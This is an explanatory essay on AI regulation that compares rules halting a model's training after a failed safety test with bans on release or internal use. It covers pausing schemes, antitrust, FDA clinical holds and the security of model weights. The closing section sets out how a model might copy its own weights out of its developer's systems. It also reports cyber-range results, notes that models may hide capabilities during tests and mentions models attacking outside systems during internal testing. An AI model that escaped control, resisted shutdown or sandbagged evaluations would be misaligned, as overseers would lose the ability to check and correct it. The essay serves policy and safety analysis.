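# Halting training or banning deployment: stop-if-fails rules in AI regulation

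## What would a stop-if-fails rule require?

A stop-if-fails rule is an AI regulation that requires a developer to halt a model's training if the model fails a specified safety test during training. The usual alternative is a deployment ban, which doesn't restrict training. A narrow ban forbids only release, which means making the model available to anyone outside the company that built it. A broader ban also forbids internal use, which means using the unreleased model within that company.

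Both kinds of rule concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In their safety policies, companies have tended to treat release as the point at which a model becomes dangerous, much as regulators do with cars and medicines. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, questions this approach in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that thieves can steal an unreleased model, that staff can misuse it, and that it can act against its developer's intentions during training or internal use. If so, a regulator who waits for release may act too late. But a rule about training is harder to write than a rule about release, because training is long, happens in phases and produces usable models along the way.

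### From raw data to released model

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In pretraining, the training software runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little refinement. Post-training follows, and the part most relevant here is reinforcement learning (RL),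 in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

"Training run" deliberately covers all of this computation, from pretraining to the last round of RL. According to the same review, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a rule confined to pretraining would stop applying just before models gain much of their new ability.

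Frontier companies publish few details of their training runs. The well-documented runs are of much smaller models, such as Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion weights from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the main model. Pretraining, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. At market rates the chips would have cost $2.75 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

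The 47 days include the time the team lost to crashes. Engineers can restart a crashed run because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights partway through training. So stopping a run and resuming it is routine, at least technically. A checkpoint is also a working model, though less capable than the finished one. The Allen Institute published its intermediate checkpoints for anyone to download.

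Once a model is good enough to be useful, employees usually get it before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and employees can then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. Training can also continue after release. Ettinger and colleagues continued RL for another 21 days after Olmo 3 came out and published the stronger result as Olmo 3.1. A stop-if-fails rule therefore has to specify whether a model already on the market can still count as a model in training.

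### What it means to fail

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the relevant tests into two types. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack or help someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and stays within its instructions. Testers might check whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it.

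A model fails a capability evaluation when it succeeds at the dangerous task being tested. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability is an example of one possible threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at this level as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at this level, the first of its models to reach it.

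Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this heuristic, capability results determine whether a model counts as highly dangerous, and alignment results help show whether the developer can handle it safely.

The two failures call for different repairs. If a model is too good at breaking into networks, its developer can respond with better security, monitoring and limits on access, without changing its weights. But a developer whose model disobeys instructions will probably want to change the model itself, and the standard way to do that is further training. A rule that halts all training after a failed alignment evaluation would therefore block the most obvious repair, unless it contains an exception.

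### Where a rule can apply

A regulator can intervene at five points in a model's life.

| Point | What a rule there forbids | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Starting the run | Train smaller models; use existing ones |
| During training | Continuing the run | Keep the checkpoint, and use it unless another rule forbids that |
| Before internal use | Putting the model to work in the company | Finish training; store the weights |
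| Before release | Offering the model to outsiders | Finish training; use the model in-house |
| After release | Continuing to offer the model | Train a successor |

Company policies already combine several of these points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025, and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Some companies set a separate threshold (the test result or level of ability at which a rule takes effect) for each. Meta's policy attached "do not release" to a high level of risk and "stop development" to a critical one. Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, regardless of any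 plans for release.

The Emirati company G42 said it would restrict deployment if it could not protect a model adequately against misuse, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it could not protect the weights adequately against theft. This distinction seems sensible, because customers can misuse a model only once it is deployed, but its weights can be stolen before then, and further training makes them more valuable to a thief.

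A rule that applies before training usually requires approval. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer might one day need permission from an outside auditor or a regulator to go ahead with a risky run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI applies a similar idea to runs already under way. The company believes structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead.

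Approval and stop-if-fails rules have opposite defaults. Under a stop-if-fails rule, a training run continues unless a test goes badly, while under an approval rule it can't proceed until someone makes a good enough argument for it. The two rules might lead to much the same decisions if the tests are excellent, but they lead to different ones if the tests are poor. A test that detects nothing lets every run continue under a stop-if-fails rule, but gives no grounds for allowing a run under an approval rule.

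### The parts of the rule

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a pausing scheme, one of which is a legal duty. In that version, the law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor to test their models. If a model fails, the developer must pause and notify a regulator. The auditor then investigates under the supervision of the regulator, which can impose fines and decides when work may resume.

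Any such law has to say whom it covers. Alaga and Schuett would limit the scheme to frontier models, meaning those that roughly match or exceed the average ability of the best existing models and differ from them in scale, design or behaviour. This definition is reasonable but awkward as a legal test, because nobody knows how capable a model will be before training it. A compute threshold, a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training, is cruder, but a developer can work out in advance whether a planned run will cross it.

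The law must then define the test, including what evaluators look for, who writes it and who runs it. It must also set a standard for elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Otherwise, a developer that runs its own test could pass because it made little effort.

The rule also needs a threshold for halting a run. Alaga and Schuett want it to be very high, because halting is intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave open how to balance these aims, which is probably the hardest detail of the scheme to settle.

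A stop-if-fails rule must require some tests during the training run. If the law calls for tests only at the end of pretraining and the end of post-training, no result can interrupt either stage. The interval between tests matters too, because a model that crosses the threshold the day after a test will go on training until the next one. METR's comparison shows that companies have set different schedules. Naver, a Korean company, aimed to test every three months, and sooner if performance had grown sixfold. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods. Microsoft ran a first round of tests during pretraining, another after it and another before deployment.

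A duty to halt must define what stops. Alaga and Schuett include pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and the development of similar models, yet they also list fine-tuning among the ways to make the model safer during the pause. Legislators would have to resolve that tension. The duty also assumes that the developer can stop, a point that *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to interrupt AI systems, makes about existing commitments. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", defined to include ceasing to train. OpenAI has since built a system of this kind, called Control Room, which EconoTimes reports can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

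Finally, the rule would need to set conditions for resuming, which determine whether a halt is a pause or a termination. In a pause, the developer keeps the checkpoint, deals with the problem and continues from there, whereas a termination ends the run for good and leaves the developer with only the last checkpoint for the money spent. Alaga and Schuett, who have pauses in mind, suggest that the standard for resuming might be stricter than the standard for stopping, so that a model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set. If no model can meet that standard, the pause becomes a termination even though no one decided to end the run.

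Companies paused training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to RL on the latest models that the company intended to deploy, while engineers hardened the research systems and extended monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, until smaller runs and evaluations could provide more evidence of alignment. It did not abandon either the RL on those models or the planned run, and no law required it to stop.

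### One run under three rules

Suppose a developer begins a training run that will last 100 days and cost $10 million a day, or $1 billion in total. It plans to test the model on days 25, 50 and 75. The model passes on day 25 and fails on day 50. Assume that the failure is genuine and that the finished model would also fail if training continued.

Under a stop-if-fails rule, the developer halts the run on day 50, having spent $500 million, and is left with a half-trained checkpoint. The checkpoint has taken half the days and dollars of a full run, but it has just failed the test, so it shouldn't be assumed to be only half as dangerous. The halt alone doesn't prevent people in the company from using it. Alaga and Schuett thought it inconsistent to make a developer stop training a model while letting it deploy the same model, so in this example the checkpoint stays in storage. If the developer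 meets the conditions for resuming after a 30-day pause, the run ends on day 130. If it never meets them, training does not resume.

Under a ban on release, the developer can keep training after day 50, spend the remaining $500 million and have a finished model on day 100. It cannot sell access to the model, but its own engineers can use it to write code or help develop the next one.

If a deployment ban also covers internal use, the developer still finishes training the same model and spends the same amount on it, but then stores the weights and nobody runs them.

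| Rule | Spent by day 100 | What exists on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-if-fails, run not resumed | $500 million | A half-trained checkpoint in storage |
| Ban on release | $1 billion | A finished model in use inside the company |
| Ban on release and internal use | $1 billion | A finished model in storage |

The last row should look a little strange, because the company spends $500 million completing a model that it may not use. If it expected the ban to hold, it would have good reason to stop voluntarily on day 50, and the broad ban would then work much like a stop-if-fails rule. It would continue if it hoped to train the fault away by day 100, or to get the ban lifted. Bans have a real advantage here, because they leave the developer free to attempt a repair in the second half of the run. The drawback is that the model keeps training, and probably becomes more capable, whether or not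 the repair is working.

The example simplifies in two ways that matter for later arguments. First, real training runs don't use compute at a constant rate. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on half as many chips for the first nine and a half days as for the next 35. Second, the example doesn't separate the phases of training. If the invented run divided its time as Olmo 3 did, pretraining would last until about day 84, and all three tests would take place before RL began. A frontier developer may well give RL a larger share of the time, but a tester on day 50 could easily be looking at a model quite unlike the finished one.

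Weights exist on day 100 in every row of the table. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than use or release. A company can end the risks from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing it, but the weights can still be stolen after training stops. If training halts on day 50, a thief could get only the half-trained checkpoint, but the developer still has to guard it.

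## Who has proposed halting training, and on what grounds?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the best-known call to halt AI training, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposed pause did not depend on any test, so it would have stopped harmless training runs along with dangerous ones. That September, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers stop only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Later proposals differ considerably on what should stop and why.

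### When one company's failure stops the others

Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step process for pausing work on frontier models. Evaluators test these models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer then isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

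During the pause, a developer would halt training runs in progress, delay scheduled ones, keep the failed model and similar models off the market, restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain whether the research itself should stop.

The third step extends these restrictions to competitors. If one developer's model fails on day 50 of a 100-day run, a rival on day 80 of a similar run would have to stop too, even if its own model had passed every test so far. The rival might also have to restrict a product it already sells. How many developers must stop therefore depends on how "similar" is defined. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but leave the measure open. Frontier models have enough in common that a loose definition could halt most of the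 industry, while a rival could avoid stopping under a strict one by pointing to a difference in design.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
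| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, because a company could skip the tests or run them in a way that guarantees a pass. A contract is more binding, but a developer could break it and pay the penalty, which may be small next to the profits from a leading model. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance of benefit and practicality. They want the law to impose the duty eventually, partly because only then does a democratic government take part in the decision. Under coordination, a company that is ahead could also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and one that is behind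 might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

They proposed halting training because they expected further scaling to make a dangerous model more dangerous, and because they hoped a pause would give safety researchers time to study a real dangerous model instead of a toy one. They acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported these benefits. They also wrote that most risk scenarios require deployment. On that view, theft and internal use are secondary concerns, and the main reason to stop a training run is to avoid building a more dangerous model.

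In support, they cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But "sufficiently" leaves the threshold open, so people with very different thresholds in mind can all agree.

During a pause, developers could also improve their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when they can use their computing power again. Alaga and Schuett reply that the restrictions need to slow capabilities research itself. That may be right, but it would extend the scheme even further beyond halting a single training run.

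### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to stop producing something closely resembles a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefits of an anticompetitive scheme as a defence.

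Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to avoid the antitrust problem. Each developer could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. An auditor could pass on the news of a failed test, so that rivals never communicate directly. They also suggest that American developers avoid any restriction on prices or output that would let them profit, and not retaliate against companies that stay out. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers, and they decline to say whether a pausing agreement would be legal. Using an auditor probably gives less protection than it seems to, because competition authorities can find collusion even where rivals communicate only through a third party.

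Governments could solve the antitrust problem more directly. Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under that law, and the federal government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. A legal duty to halt would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the state and wouldn't need an agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to pausing by contract, but a weak argument against a stop-if-fails rule that a legislature imposes.

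### Putting a regulator in charge

Another early proposal would have a national regulator work with outside experts, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs. Each safety standard would combine a trigger with an obligation. The preferred trigger was a capability, meaning anything that a person with a given budget and unrestricted access could get the system to do. A filter that blocks harmful answers would not count in the model's favour if it were cheap to remove. Suggested triggers included beating every human competitor in a leading hacking contest and autonomous replication, the ability of a model with access to its own weights to run copies of itself and earn enough to pay for the computing.

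Where testing for a capability would cost too much, the regulator could use a proxy, such as training compute or a forecast from weaker models. The many possible obligations included security audits, limits on the number of users, and a ban on training beyond a set amount of compute until the developer met a condition. For example, the condition might be that the regulator accepted a safety argument, or that hired testers searched for hazards for several months and found none. The proposal did not explain when the regulator should halt training rather than impose a milder obligation.

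The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, later offered Congress a much more specific draft law, the "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act", in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*, and his account shows three separate ways it could stop a training run.

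The first is a true stop-if-fails rule. It applies to "medium-concern" systems, initially defined as those whose final training run uses at least 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The developer must register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, the developer must report this and stop training. The system then counts as "high-concern", and the bill requires a permit to train such systems, so in effect the developer needs a permit to resume.

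The second halt is in the permit process. An applicant must predict how the model's capabilities will develop and explain why they are safe. It must also plan what to do if the predictions are wrong, including a possible full halt and a report to the government. This seems a clever addition, because an unexpected jump in ability can be a warning even if the model is far below any fixed threshold.

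The third is an emergency power that would let the President suspend permits or order a general moratorium for up to a year. Anyone who knowingly defied an emergency order would face 10 to 25 years in prison. The Center's director, Green-Lowe, defended the emergency powers in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, arguing that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". TheZvi supported most of its aims but thought the compute threshold too low. He also worried that a company would have to assemble expensive resources before knowing what would qualify it for a permit. The 80% trigger is a fixed benchmark score, so it works as an alarm only while ordinary frontier models score below it. Once they all pass it, the halt becomes a routine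 stop in every run for the developer to file paperwork. The trigger also gives developers a reason to keep scores down. The bill made deliberate sabotage of a benchmark a misdemeanour, and TheZvi thought it should be a felony.

The Center for AI Policy later shifted its emphasis to deployment. Its successor bill would require a permit for deployment, after an independent audit, and would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

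Halting also appears in plans for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, and would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause. The project would also need a safety case before each new stage, and a board with authority from Congress could refuse to let it train a new model. The plan therefore combines a stop-if-fails rule with an approval rule. Because there would be only one developer, it would not require agreement among competitors.

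### Danger to people who never use the model

These proposals explain how to stop training in more detail than why training is dangerous, while METR's January 2025 essay focuses more on the danger. METR argues that testing products before sale, as manufacturers do when they crash-test cars or check toys for choking hazards, works because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally.

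METR argues that training is harder to reverse than use or release, because the weights remain after a run stops. The argument is good but needs two qualifications. First, a company can delete the weights, which ends the risk of theft if nobody has copied them, although few companies would want to destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Second, a developer can reverse a release only if it keeps the weights to itself and lets customers use the model through its own servers, because it can't get published weights back.

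The argument also fits a stop-if-fails rule imperfectly. If possessing a dangerous model is itself the problem, a halt on day 50 comes too late to prevent it, because the model that failed the test already exists. The halt only prevents the developer from training a more dangerous one. Someone who takes irreversibility seriously should want to act before the dangerous capability appears, which requires forecasts or advance approval.

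METR recommends that developers forecast what their models will be able to do and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to secure their existing weights before building more powerful models, monitor internal use, and publish how they will decide whether to scale up. It does not recommend a general duty to halt. Its closest recommendation is that companies avoid developing models their safeguards can't handle, which leaves each company to judge its own safeguards.

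In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků, a researcher at the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all and to require safety guarantees before development begins. This combination of outright prohibitions and an approval rule would prevent some training runs from starting, and it doesn't depend on a model failing a test partway through.

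Some of Janků's reasons support demanding more evidence before training starts better than they support a stop-if-fails rule. He argues that tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities, which may emerge only when people use a model in the real world or add tools to it. He also thinks advanced models may come to recognise tests and hide what they can do. If he is right, a test halfway through training could miss dangerous capabilities for the same reasons, and legislators should trust stop-if-fails rules less.

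His argument about theft and accidental spread applies to both kinds of rule. A developer may create a dangerous model by mistake, or deliberately to study it, and then lose control of it without ever meaning to release it. His example is the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. This is evidence that weights can spread against a developer's wishes, but it is weaker evidence about models that never leave the company, because Meta had already been sharing LLaMA with outside researchers.

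### Pathogens, nuclear technology and dams

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that safety-critical technologies are normally regulated in development, deployment and use together, but this leaves open what regulating development should involve. METR points out that society requires strong security from researchers who study dangerous pathogens and from developers of nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. The comparison supports protecting model weights early, but it does not show that work should stop when a test goes badly, since a laboratory with good enough security may keep a dangerous pathogen and go on studying it.

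Janků, for the Centre for Future Generations, makes a closer comparison, with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Here the experiment itself can create the hazard, as a training run can. Pathogen research has also had a stop-if-fails rule. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health required researchers on a coronavirus grant to stop experiments with any engineered virus that grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, and to send in their data. The trigger was clear because it compared one measurable quantity with a known baseline, but it relied on the researchers to report their own results. In October 2021 the agency told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, the nonprofit that held the grant, had not immediately reported a finding from its engineered-virus experiments, although the grant required it to. AI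 regulators would face the same problem with self-reported tests, and AI evaluators rarely have so simple a threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that frontier models are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A tester can easily fail to measure an ability that nobody expected.

Model weights are harder to control than nuclear material in some ways and easier in others. Uranium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it and notice when some is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. This makes the case for acting early stronger for AI. However, a developer can erase its copies of a model, which is impossible with plutonium, and a thief still needs suitable chips to run the stolen weights.

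Thresholds in other industries often arrive late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* gives the example of federally owned dams in the United States, which had no safety guidelines until 1978, after several major failures that decade. This history is a reason to write AI rules before a disaster. The thresholds in these proposals are so vague partly because there is no comparable record of AI failures to base them on.

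### The FDA's clinical hold

The FDA has a procedure much closer to a stop-if-fails rule, called a clinical hold, which is an order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one under way. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. The trial may generally begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a hold. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, and too little information to assess that risk.

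If the FDA suspends a trial, the company may not recruit new participants. It must also take existing ones off the drug, unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA explains its reasons in writing. Once the company has responded to all of them, the agency has 30 days to reply, and the trial can't resume until the FDA allows it.

Three features of the FDA's power to halt trials would carry over well to AI. The FDA doesn't need a single numerical threshold, so a developer could not escape a hold by keeping one benchmark score just below the line. The agency can also act because a company has supplied too little evidence, which would help when a test is so weak that every model passes. And it can impose a partial hold, which might forbid higher doses while the rest of the trial continues. An AI regulator could similarly stop a developer from making a model more capable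 but still allow the fine-tuning needed to repair it, which would ease a problem that *Coordinated Pausing* leaves unresolved.

The comparison with FDA drug review is weaker on evidence. FDA reviewers can count injuries among trial participants and often compare them with a group that did not receive the drug. *How should AI be regulated?*, a commentator's essay, objects that the effects of most products are too diffuse to test in a trial. This objection is persuasive for AI's broad effects on society, but less persuasive against a narrow test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network.

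The more basic difference is that a clinical hold doesn't stop development. The company can't give the drug to people, but it may still manufacture it, alter its chemistry and test it on animals, because a drug that isn't given to people endangers almost nobody. The closest equivalent for AI is an order to stop using a model, inside the company or outside it, while training continues. To justify halting training too, a regulator also needs METR's premise that a model can harm outsiders before anyone has chosen to give it to them.

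## How can a model that was never released get out?

Criminals or foreign governments might steal an unreleased model's weights, employees might leak them, or a capable enough model might copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Security specialists call all of these exfiltration. The model could then run beyond its developer's control, and the developer would have no way to recall it.

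### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). If "a few" means eight, a common number for one server, training takes 1,250 to 12,500 times as many chips as running the model.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, where a government can watch for big training runs. Watching every cluster of a few chips would be much harder. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained, because controlling the finished models may prove prohibitively difficult. He considers a ban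 on training runs above a compute threshold, which would apply without waiting for a model to fail a test.

A thief with one server could run only a few copies of a stolen model at once, too few to serve millions of customers or staff a research laboratory. But some harms need only one copy working for a few hours, so this limit hardly matters for them.

Model weights are also small enough to carry. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at about a terabyte. That much data fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

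Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many machines. To finish in months, developers divide the training examples among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the weights, and the groups regularly combine their adjustments. Every saved checkpoint is another copy. In reinforcement learning, some machines typically run copies of the model to produce attempts at tasks while others update it. A company that wants to guard the model therefore has to guard a whole data centre. If it later deletes every copy, it has no established way to prove this to anyone else.

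A stolen copy of a model can be used indefinitely, but it matters less as other developers catch up. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years at the low estimate, or about 28 after two years at the high one. The extra danger from a theft is therefore probably greatest in the first few years, when few others could build a similar model.

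### Theft by outsiders

The usual scale for measuring protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, there are 38 distinct ways to attack. The report estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop.

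| Level | Attackers that the security should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the attacking state gives to stealing the weights. A company might withstand an intelligence agency's routine attempts but lose the weights once the agency makes them a priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place.

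AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most recent dated estimate appears to be from a May 2025 talk on data-centre security by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force working towards SL5. She put most frontier companies at about the end of SL2 and moving into SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much lower. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also puts most of them at SL2 to SL3.

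This is weak evidence about any particular company, because Thiergart was giving her own impression eighteen months ago and companies have improved their security since. For example, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra.

There is better evidence that no company has reached SL5. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, focuses on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as building suitable facilities and buying hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 alone, because it requires counterintelligence support and physically isolated sites that only a government can provide. It adds that each further layer of protection costs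 a company much more, while most of the benefit goes to society.

If Thiergart's estimate still holds, a typical frontier company could stop a criminal gang but not a determined state. States and their companies want what American developers have. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had run large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These campaigns used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, but it requires access to the model. A ban on release would therefore block the main way to distill a model, but it would not stop a thief from stealing the weights.

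### Leaks by insiders

The few documented losses of model weights were leaks. In 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count. It cited news reports on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The Meta and Mistral leaks were closer to failed limited releases than to thefts of a secret model, because both companies had already shared their models with outsiders. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer. No theft of a never-shared frontier model appears to have become public since.

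The lack of known thefts of frontier model weights is somewhat reassuring about criminals and activists, because a criminal would probably have tried to sell or ransom stolen weights, and an activist would have posted them online. It is much less reassuring about states, because an intelligence agency that copied a model would keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. The case for a serious risk of state theft therefore depends on estimates of states' capabilities rather than on a record of past thefts.

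Insiders have taken other secrets. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, even though Google is reputed to be one of the industry's leaders in security. Such know-how is harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep its weights on guarded servers, while its training techniques also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

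A company can do a good deal to limit one disloyal employee's ability to take a model's weights, because most staff need to use the model but not to read the whole weights file. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. It thought companies could carry out most of the measures it listed as urgent within about a year. But Thiergart said in 2025 that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops.

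### Could a model copy itself out?

To escape unaided, a model would have to get access to its own weights, move them (roughly a terabyte of data) past the company's monitoring, and find chips to run on. To survive for long, it would also have to pay for those chips or take them, and avoid being shut down. It would need both the ability to do all this and the inclination to try. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other, because a model may have either without the other.

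Most of the recent evidence is about whether models can break into networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

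By December, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

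| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, so the model already had this ability at a stage when a ban on release offers no protection.

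The test had limitations. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The lack of safeguards matters less here, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training, and that training may not stop a model that is trying to escape.

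More importantly, breaking into a company network is only part of what escape requires. The range did not measure whether a model could take its own weights and set itself up elsewhere. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 did not show this either. OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*), but a model can attack an outside server without moving its weights.

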